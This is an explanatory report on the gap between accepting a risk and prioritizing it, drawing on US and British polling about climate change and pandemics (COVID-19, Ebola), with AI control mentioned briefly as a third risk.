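# Why the Public Can Accept a Risk Without Making It a Priority: Climate Change, Pandemics and AI

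## What it means to accept a risk without prioritizing it

People accept a risk when they agree that it is real or serious. They prioritize it when they place it above the other problems that compete for their attention, money and votes. Many people accept the risks of climate change, pandemics and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI), but very few put them first. The clearest evidence on priority in the United States comes from a monthly Gallup poll that asks adults to name the country's most important problem. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the high cost of living or inflation. One percent named the environment, pollution or climate change, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, and fewer than 0.5% named cancer, diseases or viruses.

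Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest is technology, which could also include complaints about smartphones, while a respondent who fears losing a job to AI might be counted under unemployment. The 1% is therefore a rough guide to how many Americans put AI first, and it does not show how many were thinking of a loss of human control, meaning a state in which people can no longer direct or correct AI systems that shape important outcomes. The environment and disease categories are also broader than climate change and pandemics. Even so, none of these categories rose above 1% in any month from January to September 2026. Small changes between months mean little because the July survey reached 1,200 adults by telephone, so 1% of that sample is about a dozen people.

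### Acceptance, worry, priority, salience and political demand

A low figure in Gallup's table can reflect many different states of mind. A voter who says without hesitating that climate change is a serious problem has accepted the risk, but that doesn't commit her to any view of how it ranks against other concerns.

Worry is the concern a person feels, and Ruth feels only a little. She can go weeks without feeling uneasy about the climate, although she never stops believing that the problem is serious.

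A problem's priority is the rank a person gives it when it competes with other problems. Suppose Ruth ranks climate change second, behind the cost of rent and groceries. A pollster who asks her to name only one problem will record the cost of living and won't learn that she is also concerned about climate change.

Salience is how readily a problem comes to mind and how much it weighs in political choices. For Ruth, the salience of climate change varies with the season. In July, when the heat keeps her indoors, she thinks about the climate and notices what candidates propose to do about it. By October she has mostly stopped. According to Good Authority, a political science publication, a hot summer or a wildfire can also lead people to set aside their concerns about crime or health care, even though nothing has happened to relieve those concerns.

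Political demand consists of votes, donations, protest and contact with officials that change what politicians expect to gain or lose by acting. Ruth is among the majority who say in surveys that climate change is serious, but she creates no political demand for action on it. She has never written to her representative about the climate, and she votes for the same party every time, so her representative could ignore the subject for a whole career and keep her vote.

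### The two main survey questions

Pollsters use two main types of question to find out how people rank problems. The older is the most-important-problem question, which Gallup words as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) marks it as open-ended, so the interviewer reads out no list. Respondents have to recall problems themselves, compare the ones that come to mind and stop after an answer or two. Gallup then sorts the answers into categories. Because some people give more than one answer, the percentages added up to more than 130 in every month from January to September 2026.

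Gallup has also asked a version of the question outside the United States. Between March and October 2025, it polled about 1,000 people aged 15 and older in each of 107 countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The economy was the most common answer in Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), with a median of 23% across countries, followed by work at 10%, politics and government at 8% and safety at 7%.

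When people name a problem in their own words, their answers vary so much that even the most common one can have a small share. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, counted the terms people used when asked for the nation's single most important problem. Only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents used the most common term, "inflation". The 1% for climate change looks less extreme compared with 7% than with the majorities who say that climate change is serious.

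Importance ratings are much easier to give. The pollster reads out a list of issues and asks how important each one is, usually to the respondent's vote. Respondents don't have to remember an issue or choose between two of them, and they can call every one "extremely important". In October 2026 Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters to rate 11 issues this way. Half called the economy extremely important, half said the same of healthcare, and 47% said it of the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, which relayed a report in The Hill. Climate change came last, at 29%. Party affects how freely people give high ratings. Democrats rated most of the issues as more important than Republicans did, as Saad (2026) noted for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

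Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (August 2025) asked the same people to rate how important each of ten issues would be to their vote for Congress, and then to choose the most important. Forty percent said climate change was very important and another 30% said it was somewhat important, but only 7% chose it as the most important. Gun laws fell further, from 46% who called them very important to 1% who chose them. The second question was less demanding than Gallup's open question because it supplied a list, but having to choose one issue still removed most of the apparent support for both issues.

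Healthcare and democracy follow a similar pattern, though neither is a remote or speculative subject. In March 2026, 61% of Americans worried "a great deal" about healthcare access and affordability, the highest figure for any of the 16 issues in Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*, but 3% named healthcare as the country's most important problem that month. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters told the Pew Research Center that the future of democracy was very important to their vote. In Gallup's September table, 3% named elections, election reform or democracy as the most important problem.

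A wide gap between the open question and the rating is therefore normal, and a figure of 1% on the open question does not by itself prove that the public is indifferent. The rating can also show differences that the open question misses. Healthcare was at the top of Gallup's October rating and climate change at the bottom, although both had tiny shares of the open answers. Climate change was also near the bottom of a similar list that Gallup gave voters in 2018, when roughly half still considered it important to their vote. Experiments that vary the wording of the questions are needed to measure how much of the gap comes from wording.

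Some polls fall between the two instruments. YouGov used to ask people how important each issue was and then have them choose among the issues they had rated equally; since June 2025 it has shown them the whole list at once. In another poll, voters chose three issues from a list of 21. Rowland (2026) reported in *Poll*, for the news service The Center Square, that 46% chose inflation and 13% chose the national debt and government spending, in a year when the federal deficit reached $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, a scholar of public opinion, told Rowland that people feel price rises immediately, whereas government debt is abstract and absent from their daily lives. Her explanation might also apply to the risks of climate change, pandemics and AI, which most people do not encounter day to day.

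### Importance and problem status

The phrase "most important problem" combines two separate judgements. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien took them apart in a working paper, *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003). He started from a standard model of voting in which people prefer the politician whose positions lie closest to their own. Each voter gives each issue a weight, *b*, and the weights add up to 1. The weight is the issue's importance to that voter. The degree to which the issue is a problem is the distance between what the voter wants, *S*, and what the voter is getting, *Q*. In the simplest version of the model, the two combine by multiplication:

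important problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

A person's most important problem is the issue with the largest product when how much it matters to them is multiplied by how badly things are going. An issue that matters a great deal to someone can still score low if things are going well, and so can a large failure that the person does not much care about.

The numbers in Ruth's answers are invented to show the arithmetic. She gives healthcare the most weight, but she has good insurance and few complaints. Her dissatisfaction with the cost of living depends on whether prices are rising quickly.

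| Issue | Weight | Gap while prices rise quickly | Product | Gap after prices settle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.45 | 3 | 1.35 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Climate change | 0.30 | 6 | 1.80 | 6 | 1.80 |
| Cost of living | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

While prices are rising quickly, Ruth names the cost of living, even though it has the smallest weight of the three. Once prices settle, she names climate change. Neither her opinion about the climate nor the climate itself has changed, but a pollster who saw only her answers might conclude that she had become more concerned about climate change.

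Wlezien checked the idea against Gallup's answers from 1945 to 2000. After 1973, when the necessary data were available to him, more people named economic problems when leading economic indicators weakened, and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia, his measure of threat, grew. Mentions of the economy also tended to fall when mentions of foreign affairs rose, but only in the earlier half of the 1945–2000 series. Gallup's 107-country study fits the idea too. Physical safety outranks every other concern in countries that have been through war or severe instability, but rarely comes first in peaceful ones. People in peaceful countries presumably value their safety too, but have less reason to call it a problem.

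Replacing the word "problem" with "issue" does not solve the difficulty. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers to the two versions were strikingly similar and mostly followed how badly things were going. They concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". Respondents may also disagree about whose priorities the pollster wants. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished a personal reading of "most important issue" (the one that matters most to the respondent) from a contextual reading (the one at the top of the national agenda). Using data from the 2005 British election, he found that people often cited issues prominent in the campaign without being particularly knowledgeable about them. On the contextual reading, a person who cares deeply about pandemics could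 still answer "the economy" because it dominates the national agenda.

### Issue publics

National percentages also don't show how concern is distributed. A figure of ten percent could mean that everyone cares slightly or that one person in ten cares intensely, and politicians have reason to treat the two cases differently. Political scientists use the term "issue public" for the minority of citizens who care enough about an issue to follow it and vote on it. The idea goes back to Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*.

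In *Government policy and citizen passion*, the psychologist Jon Krosnick (1990) reported that citizens who attach great personal importance to a policy attitude think about it often, see competing candidates as far apart on it and base their presidential preferences on it. These attitudes also resist change and stay stable for long periods. He concluded that the American public consists of many small issue publics, and that most people belong to very few of them, depending on their interests, social identities and values. Political elites have difficulty changing the views of people in these groups. Zaller later listed issue publics among the kinds of opinion he had left out of his book on how political elites shape public opinion.

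A small issue public can outweigh a large majority that votes on other grounds, because politicians care about votes that might change. Suppose a legislator won her last election by 5,000 votes out of 100,000. Seventy thousand of her constituents favour a law to limit emissions, but they will vote as they did before whatever she does. Three thousand of her supporters oppose the law and will switch to her rival if she backs it. Each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to the rival, so her margin falls by 6,000 and she loses by 1,000. If she wants to keep her seat, she will side with the 3% against the 70%. The same arithmetic would help the law if the 3,000 committed voters supported it.

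This influence makes representation less equal. Claassen (2013) objected that optimistic accounts of issue publics neglect inequalities of political voice, which matter when active citizens want different things from inactive ones.

People also may not be able to report accurately which issues drive their votes. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, examined items in the 1979 and 1980 American national election surveys that asked how important different issues were to each respondent. In theory, voters should give more weight to the issues they call important when judging candidates, but Niemi and Bartels found no such difference. Their result is hard to reconcile with Krosnick's, and it is a reason not to assume that the 29% who called climate change extremely important in October 2026 would all vote on it. Gallup's open question is no better for counting these voters,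 since it misses anyone who, like Ruth, ranks the climate second. Estimating how many people would change their vote over climate change, pandemics or AI requires evidence about what voters do.

### From acceptance to policy

People who campaign about a neglected risk usually hope that awareness will eventually produce laws. For that to happen, people who accept the risk have to worry about it enough, compared with their other worries, to make it a priority. They then have to vote, donate or write a letter because of it, and enough of them have to act for officials to change policy. Ruth accepts the risk fully but worries about it only a little, so in her case the process stops early. An issue public can also obtain a law while the majority ignores the issue, and officials can act on expert advice without public pressure.

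Two hypotheses from psychology could explain why people who are sincerely concerned about a risk still don't make it a priority. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. If so, a campaign that made people more afraid of AI could leave them less worried about the climate. According to the "single action bias" hypothesis, taking one protective step relieves worry and so makes further steps less likely. A voter who has installed solar panels or signed a petition may, if this is right, feel that she has done enough.

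## Climate change in repeated surveys: majority concern, low ranking

Climate change has the longest polling record of the three risks. Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about it, and for more than a decade other pollsters have asked where it ranks among the country's problems. Worry in 2026 is close to its highest recorded level, but a smaller share of Americans give climate change a high priority than in 2020.

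### Acceptance and rank in the Yale and George Mason surveys

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a survey that Yale University and George Mason University have run since 2008. The researchers questioned 1,068 adults between April 17 and 26, 2026. Sixty-eight percent thought global warming was happening, 16% thought it was not, and 16% did not know. When the undecided were asked for their best guess, 78% of all respondents thought it was happening or leaned that way. Fifty-nine percent thought humans were the main cause.

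Sixty-six percent were at least "somewhat worried", but only 29% were "very worried". More than half of those who were worried therefore chose the milder answer, and many of them may resemble Ruth. Sixty-nine percent of adults rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends.

For the previous edition of the survey, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2025) asked 990 registered voters in November 2025 how important each of 25 issues would be to their vote for Congress in 2026. Thirty-five percent said global warming would be very important, which put it 24th. The researchers then asked each voter to choose the most important issue from those the voter had rated highest, and 1% chose global warming. The top choices were protecting democracy (18%), the cost of living (16%) and the economy (12%).

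The same people answered both questions, so the drop from 35% to 1% came from individual voters answering the two differently. Fewer than one in twenty of those who called global warming very important then chose it.

Global warming had a higher rank on the second question, 17th, but only about ten voters chose it, so a few different answers could have moved it several places. Ranks also depend on what else is on the list. *‘Policy problem from hell’ takes a back seat in midterm elections* (Sternberg, 2022) reported that the same series ranked global warming 24th of 29 issues in April 2022. It was also 24th in November 2025, but with only one issue below it instead of five.

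### Party and age

The 35% is an average of two very different electorates. The November 2025 results by party and ideology were as follows.

| Registered voters | Should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress | Very important to their vote | Most important issue to their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 35% | 1% |
| Liberal Democrats | 86% | 65% | 3% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 74% | 56% | 1% |
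| Liberal and moderate Republicans | 25% | 15% | 1% |
| Conservative Republicans | 12% | 4% | 0% |

Climate change ranks low nationally partly because many Republicans do not regard it as a serious problem. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center poll, most Republicans and Republican-leaning adults called it a small problem, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). For these people, there is no gap between accepting the risk and making it a priority. Some also oppose government action. When Pew asked adults in 2024 about 20 possible goals for the president and Congress, 12% said that dealing with climate change should not be done at all, the highest figure for any goal.

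Democrats are a better test, since most of them accept the risk. Sixty-one percent told the Yale and George Mason researchers that global warming would be very important to their vote. But only 2% chose it as their most important issue, while 30% chose protecting democracy. Even among liberal Democrats, global warming ranked 13th by the share who called it very important. The national average therefore understates how much Democrats care about the climate, but even they don't put it first.

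A larger Pew survey found a similar pattern using a different question. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports how 5,103 adults rated 13 national problems in April 2026. Thirty-nine percent called climate change a very big problem, which placed it ninth. It ranked seventh among Democrats and Democratic leaners, at 63%, and last among Republicans and Republican leaners, at 14%.

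Concern differed much less by age than by party, with a gap of at most 13 points between age groups and 49 points between the parties. Forty-six percent of adults under 30 called climate change a very big problem, compared with 38% of those aged 30 to 49, 33% of those aged 50 to 64 and 40% of those 65 and older. Even among adults under 30, the most concerned group, climate change ranked eighth, behind problems such as healthcare costs (73%) and inflation (70%).

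### The American trend since 2015

Nearly every January, Pew has asked the more demanding question of whether each of about 20 goals should be "a top priority" for the president and Congress. Respondents can call as many goals a top priority as they like. The table below compares Pew's figures for climate change with the share of Americans who named an economic problem in response to Gallup's most-important-problem question in the same month.

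| January | Call climate change a top priority (Pew) | Name an economic problem (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 27% |
| 2017 | 38% | 30% |
| 2020 | 52% | 10% |
| 2021 | 38% | 9% |
| 2024 | 36% | 34% |

Democrats accounted for most of the rise to 52%. The Gazette reported that the share of Democrats calling climate change a top priority rose from 46% in 2015 to 56% in 2016 and 62% in 2017. By January 2020 it was 78%, according to Pew Research Center. The Republican share was 19% in 2015 and 15% in 2017, and Pew found no statistically significant increase among Republicans over the four years before January 2020.

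The rise coincided with a strong economy. In early 2020, 64% of Americans called protecting the environment a top priority, and 67% said the same of strengthening the economy. Pew Research Center noted that the two had never been so close in nearly two decades of surveys. Wlezien's model would predict something like this, because people who are less troubled by the economy can name another problem instead. But the economy can't account for the whole rise, since the Democratic figure climbed 16 points between January 2015 and January 2017, while the share of Americans naming an economic problem to Gallup fell only from 34% to 30%.

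A year after the peak, the share of Americans calling climate change a top priority was back to 38%, and the issue ranked 15th of 19 (Axios, 2021). COVID-19 had arrived in the meantime, and in January 2021, 78% called dealing with the coronavirus a top priority and 80% said the same of the economy. Pew had also switched from telephone interviews in 2020 to its American Trends Panel in 2021, a standing group of randomly selected adults who answer online, according to a copy of Pew's text on beSpacific. People may be more willing to call a worthy cause a top priority when speaking to an interviewer than when answering on a screen. Some of the 14-point fall could therefore be an artefact of the new method, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone.

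The comparison between 2021 and 2024 is more reliable because Pew used the panel both times. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Top Policy Priority for 2024* (2024) reports that in January 2024, 36% of Americans called climate change a top priority, including 59% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans. It ranked 18th of 20. The coronavirus had receded by then, but climate change was still a lower priority than in early 2020.

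Pew's 2026 figures come from different questions, so they cannot be added to the earlier trend, but they are similar in size. In April, 39% called climate change a very big problem, and in the autumn 41% of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that environment and climate policy was very important to their vote. The Yale and George Mason surveys can be compared over time. The share of registered voters who said global warming would be very important to their vote was 43% before the 2020 election, 39% before the 2022 and 2024 elections, and 35% in November 2025. The eight-point fall since 2020 is larger than the margin of error, though the most recent four-point drop is within it.

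Worry has not fallen in the same way. *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that 44% of adults in a March 2026 Gallup poll worried "a great deal" about global warming. The share was higher only in 2020 (46%) and 2017 (45%). In the same month, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's most important problem. The parties are as sharply divided on worry as on priority. UPI (2026) reported that 6% of Republicans worried a great deal, compared with a majority of Democrats.

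As global warming has fallen in priority, Americans have also been hearing less about it. The share who come across the subject in the media at least once a month dropped from 57% at its peak in 2021–22 to 39% in April 2026, according to Leiserowitz and colleagues, and the share who hear people they know talk about it dropped from 25% to 17%. People who rarely hear about a problem might still worry about it when a pollster raises it but not think of it unprompted. The causation could also be reversed, with editors publishing fewer stories because their readers have lost interest.

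Polls by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, show a much steeper decline, but the figures may not be comparable across years. When asked to choose the country's three most serious issues, 26.4% of Americans included climate change in 2024 and 14.5% did so in 2026. Over the same period, the share choosing "political conflict" fell from 27.2% to 0.0%. A real fall that large is implausible, so the pollster probably changed the list of answers.

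### Britain during and after the Glasgow summit

Climate change can rank first when a survey asks an open question, as it did in Britain. The polling company Ipsos telephones about 1,000 British adults for its Issues Index and asks them to name the most important issue facing the country, then other important issues. In the survey of November 5 to 11, 2021, four in ten named pollution or the environment, 16 points more than in October, and one in five called it the most important issue. This was the highest score the issue had ever received, according to the Morning Star, and it put the environment ahead of the pandemic, Brexit, the health service and the economy.

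Britain was hosting COP26, the annual United Nations climate conference, in Glasgow that month. Protests by the campaign groups Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain were also receiving extensive national coverage, according to IBISWorld's *Public concern over environmental issues in the UK*. The average for 2021–22 was 20.4%, about half the November figure, so the peak did not last long.

In January 2026, 7% of British adults named climate change as an important issue and 2% called it the most important, while 41% named immigration and 34% the economy (Ipsos, 2026). The annual climate conference had met abroad two months earlier, with no visible effect on these figures, which suggests that a summit alone does not produce a lasting rise in concern. When Britain hosted the conference in 2021, protests and news coverage coincided with it, and monthly totals cannot separate their effects.

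The issue then recovered a little. Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026) put it at 13% in August, up five points from July, which placed it in the top five. If Ipsos interviewed as many people in those months as in January, the rise is too large to be sampling error.

Many British adults still regarded climate change as important after they stopped naming it. In December 2023, 46% told King's College London that it was the most important problem facing the country or one of the most important. The figure was 52% among those aged 18 to 34 and 43% among older adults, a modest age gap like the American one. ONS (2026), from Britain's official statistics office, found that 54% considered climate change and the environment an important issue in April 2026, up slightly from 51% in ONS (2025) the previous October. It is easy for an issue to count as important in the ONS survey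 because respondents can pick several. The eight most common answers add up to 529%, so the average adult picked more than five issues, and 90% picked the cost of living.

### Distance, cost and doubt

Three common explanations for the low ranking of climate change are that people think of it as far away, that they do not want to pay to prevent it, and that they doubt anything will work. Surveys offer some support for each, but the evidence is mostly correlational.

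Psychological distance is the sense that a threat belongs to another time, another place or other people. Americans see the harm from global warming as somewhat distant. In April 2026, 68% expected it to do at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations, 62% to people in developing countries, 58% to people in the United States and 45% to themselves. But many also think the harm has already begun. Forty-six percent said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, and 47% thought it was harming people in the United States "right now". In February, YouGov (2026) found that nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects in their own lifetimes.

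Although 45% of adults expect global warming to harm them personally, only about 1% of voters choose it as their most important issue, so hardly any of the people who expect harm can be putting it first. A sense that the harm is distant therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. It might still lead some people to give climate change a low rating, but party could also explain why the two go together. A Republican who trusts politicians who call warming a minor problem may conclude from them both that it won't hurt her and that the government should attend to other matters. A film about flooding in her own county might then change neither belief.

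Willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to obtain something, is harder to assess because most polls on climate policy do not mention a price. In an April 2026 survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 65% of registered voters supported moving the economy to 100% clean energy by 2050. A voter could give that answer and still refuse to pay another $20 a month for electricity. In the same survey, 53% supported more offshore drilling for oil and gas, so at least 18% supported both. Respondents were also more likely to say that corporations and industry should do more about global warming (66%) than that they themselves should (42%).

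Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 74% of respondents believed Americans would not make major changes to their lifestyles and that technology was therefore the best way to cut greenhouse gases. Someone who believes this about other people may still be willing to change their own habits.

In the Yale and George Mason survey, 58% of voters thought that policies to replace fossil fuels would either lower the price of electricity or leave it unchanged, so fear of higher electricity bills does not seem to hold the majority back. Everyday expenses may matter more because they compete for attention. Seventy-eight percent of voters were worried about the price of gasoline, and 84% said it was affecting their family's budget. A voter in that position can rank the cost of living above the climate without changing her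 mind about climate policy or its cost, as Ruth did when prices were rising quickly.

Concern about global warming also overlaps with concern about the cost of living. Sixty-seven percent of voters thought global warming was affecting the cost of living in the United States, and 61% thought it was raising what they paid for groceries. Someone who blames drought for her food bill may still answer "high prices" to Gallup, which would count her under inflation. The overlap is probably smaller than these percentages imply, because the questions themselves suggested the link. When the researchers asked people to name, in their own words, which of their costs global warming was affecting, 13% mentioned food.

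Doubt that climate action will succeed is widespread and growing. In March 2026, 62% of Americans told Pew that the world's countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, nine points more than in 2022, Insurance Journal reported. In the Muhlenberg survey, 35% believed governments could stop the most damaging effects. Only 37% of voters were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what the federal government did about global warming, while 46% were confident they could affect their local government.

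The party figures do not fit well with the idea that people vote on other issues because they think climate change is hopeless. Democrats are more pessimistic than the public as a whole, with 69% expecting countries to do too little, but they are also far more likely to want climate change treated as a priority. That 69% share rose 18 points between 2022 and 2026, a period that included the start of President Trump's second term and his rapid reversal of older climate policies. Democrats who said countries would not do enough may have been describing the government in office and wanting it to do more. Pew asked what countries will do, but a belief that they cannot succeed would be a better reason to give up. The Muhlenberg question comes closer to measuring that belief.

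### What repeated surveys can show about individuals

Most of these polls are repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a new sample each time. This is a good way to measure how the public as a whole has changed. Researchers can also link the answers each person gave in a single survey, but they cannot tell from those answers what that person thought the year before. The Yale and George Mason researchers linked answers in this way when they asked voters to rate 25 issues and then choose one.

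Survey totals don't show how many people changed their answers. The share of voters who said global warming would be very important to their vote was 39% before the 2024 election and 35% in November 2025. If the electorate had stayed the same, anywhere from 4% to 74% of voters could have changed their answer. The low figure assumes that some voters dropped the issue and nobody took it up, and the high figure assumes that everyone in the original 39% dropped it and a different 35% took it up. Concern about the climate would be a stable trait of certain people in the first case, and they might form an issue public, whereas in the second it would be a passing mood that few people hold for long.

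The gap between parties can also change because people switch parties. Imagine 50 Democrats, 25 of whom call climate change a top priority, and 50 Republicans, 10 of whom do. The shares are 50% and 20%. If five of the concerned Republicans become Democrats and five of the unconcerned Democrats become Republicans, the shares become 60% and 10%. The gap has grown from 30 points to 50, although nobody has changed their mind about the climate. In Pew's surveys, the gap grew from 27 points in 2015 to 47 in 2024. We cannot tell from the yearly percentages how much of that growth came from Democrats becoming more concerned and how much from people who were already concerned joining the party.

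The same limit means that these surveys cannot show whether one worry drives out another. Between January 2020 and January 2021, the share of Americans who called climate change a top priority fell by 14 points as the coronavirus entered the list in second place, just behind the economy. But the whole fall could have come from the 22% of the public who did not call the coronavirus a top priority in January 2021. Pew could not have checked, because the people it telephoned in 2020 were not the panel members it questioned a year later. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after a new threat appears to find out whether it displaces an old one.

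## Pandemics before, during and after COVID-19: how an event changes priority

Unlike climate change, which has no starting date, infectious disease has a polling record that shows what happens when a risk people already take seriously suddenly becomes an emergency. Pollsters were asking Americans about infectious disease years before COVID-19 and have continued since. About half the public called it a major threat both during the 2014 Ebola outbreak and in 2025. In between, the share naming COVID-19 as the country's most important problem rose to 45% and then fell to almost zero.

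### Before 2020

In August 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2014) that the rapid spread of infectious diseases was a major threat to the United States. About as many (53%) were concerned about tension between Russia and its neighbours, and 67% called the militant group ISIS a major threat.

Ebola then reached the United States. By the time Gallup asked Americans in October to name the country's most important problem, one patient, Thomas Eric Duncan, had died of it, and two of the nurses who cared for him had caught it. Gallup (2014) found that more than one in five Americans worried about getting Ebola themselves. But only 5% named it as the country's most important problem, according to The Week's *Americans are more concerned about Ebola than poverty, terrorism, or crime*. Each of those three problems had an even smaller share, but more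 people named the economy (17%), dissatisfaction with government (16%) and unemployment (10%) than Ebola.

More Americans named Ebola when Gallup asked a narrower open question, which it asks every November, about the most urgent health problem facing the country. In 2014, 17% answered Ebola, just behind access to healthcare (19%) and its cost (18%), Gallup's editor in chief, Frank Newport, said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Americans Think Ebola Is A Top Health Care Problem* (2014). Cancer and obesity, which kill far more Americans, were at around 10%. Gallup (2014) predicted that this "flare of concern" would be temporary unless more people caught the virus in the United States. By 2018, fewer than 0.5% named any virus as the most urgent health problem.

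Other outbreaks followed a similar pattern. In a Gallup survey taken when bird flu was in the news, half of Americans were concerned about catching a deadly virus from abroad, but the most common answer to the question about urgent health problems was still the cost of healthcare and insurance. In April 2016, during the Zika epidemic, more Americans called infectious diseases a major threat than said the same of climate change (53%), according to IBTimes UK's *Isis biggest fear for Americans, cyberattacks follow close behind*.

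All these surveys took place while a disease was in the news, so they may overstate how many people accepted the risk in quieter years. They still show that acceptance was common well before COVID-19, and that a frightening outbreak with only a few American cases did not make disease a national priority.

### March and April 2020

In early March 2020, far more Americans accepted the risk of infectious disease than put it first. Pew interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between March 3 and 29, and *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* (Poushter and Fagan, 2020) divides the interviews at March 13, when President Trump declared a national emergency. Among people interviewed before the declaration, 73% called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat. In Gallup's survey from March 2 to 13, 13% of respondents named COVID-19 as the country's most important problem.

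After the declaration, the share calling infectious disease a major threat rose to 84%. In the first half of April, Gallup found that 45% named COVID-19 as the most important problem. Acceptance had risen by 11 points and priority by 32. Part of the difference arose because acceptance started at 73% and could rise by at most 27 points. But most people already believed the disease was dangerous before they made it a priority. Daily life, however, changed in those weeks as businesses closed and states ordered residents to stay at home.

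Few issues have reached 45% on Gallup's question. Since Gallup began asking it monthly in 2001, only the economy had been clearly higher, at 58% in November 2008. Terrorism reached 46% a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Iraq War peaked at 38% in February 2007. The three highest figures (58%, 46% and 45%) all came within weeks of a sudden shock.

COVID-19 kept even the economy low on the public's list of priorities. In April 2020, seven in ten Americans thought the country was in a recession or depression, but only 9% named the economy or jobs as the most important problem. Some people who had lost work may have answered "the coronavirus" because they saw it as the cause. In terms of Wlezien's model, the pandemic had created a huge gap between what people wanted and what they were getting, for nearly everyone at once.

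Poushter and Fagan found that Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about infectious disease in March, although they were 57 points apart on climate change. People without a college degree were 9 points more likely than graduates to call disease a major threat, and people with incomes below $50,000 were 10 points more likely than those who earned more.

### The decline in priority

The table below shows the share of Americans who named COVID-19 as the most important problem. The summer 2020 figures come from UPI (2020), and the 2026 figures are for Gallup's broader category of cancer, diseases and viruses.

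| Gallup survey | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 13% |
| April 2020 | 45% |
| Early June 2020 | 20% |
| July 2020 | 30% |
| August 2020 | 35% |
| March 2021 | 25% |
| April 2021 | 20% |
| May 2021 | 15% |
| June 2021 | 8% |
| March and April 2026 | No mentions |
| May to September 2026 | Under 0.5% |

The share of Americans naming COVID-19 fell by more than half between April and early June 2020, long before there was a vaccine. The police killing of George Floyd in late May set off protests across the country, and almost a fifth of Americans named race relations in June. By August the share naming race relations had dropped to 10%, and COVID-19 had regained 15 of the 25 points it had lost. Other major news can evidently lower the priority people give even a pandemic for a while.

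The decline in the spring of 2021 was different because the problem itself was easing. The share naming COVID-19 fell from 25% in March to 8% in June, which Gallup linked to the millions of vaccinations Americans were receiving each day and to states' loosening of restrictions. By June, the share was more than four-fifths below its peak 14 months earlier. The parties had also moved apart, with 12% of Democrats still naming COVID-19, compared with 4% of Republicans, Gallup reported.

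COVID-19 remained a priority for longer when people compared it only with other health problems. In November 2020, 69% of Americans named viruses as the most urgent health problem, and a year later 47% still did, according to Gallup (2021). Far fewer people named other health concerns in 2020 than before the pandemic. The share naming healthcare costs fell from 25% in 2018 to 4% in 2020, although healthcare presumably remained expensive, and then rose to 9% in 2021.

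In the following years, Research!America polls asked respondents to choose from a list the single most important health issue facing the nation. According to Research!America's *What would you say is the single most important health issue*, 51.6% chose COVID-19 in 2021, 33.3% in 2022, 10.8% in an early 2023 survey and 3.7% in 2025, well behind the cost of healthcare at 15.9%. The figure for COVID-19 in 2026 is 0.0%, probably because the pollster had removed it from the list.

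In its March and April 2026 surveys, Gallup recorded no mentions of cancer, diseases or viruses as the country's most important problem. Each survey sampled only about 1,000 adults, so a few million Americans could have held that view without appearing in the results. Even so, mentions of pandemics had fallen to zero in six years, from one of the highest figures in the question's history.

### Acceptance fell much less

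Far more people continued to accept the risk. The figures below are from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which reports what American adults said about possible threats to their country. All three surveys took place mainly online.

| Answer | March 2020 | Spring 2022 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease is a major threat | 76% | 57% | 50% |
| Infectious disease is a minor threat | 22% | 37% | 44% |
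| Infectious disease is not a threat | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Climate change is a major threat | 58% | 54% | 51% |

The share calling infectious disease a major threat fell by about a third in five years, while the share naming it the top problem fell by about 99%. The comparison is rough because only Gallup's question makes disease compete with other problems, but priority clearly fell more than perceived threat. Most of those who stopped calling infectious disease a major threat seem to have downgraded it to a minor one, and 94% of adults still considered it a threat of some kind in 2025.

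Some of the fall in acceptance may reflect Americans becoming less inclined to call things major threats in general, rather than a change in how they saw disease. The share calling terrorism a major threat also fell, from 70% to 61%, and the share for climate change fell seven points, although the share for the global economy rose. A general decline of that size is much too small to explain the 26-point fall for infectious disease.

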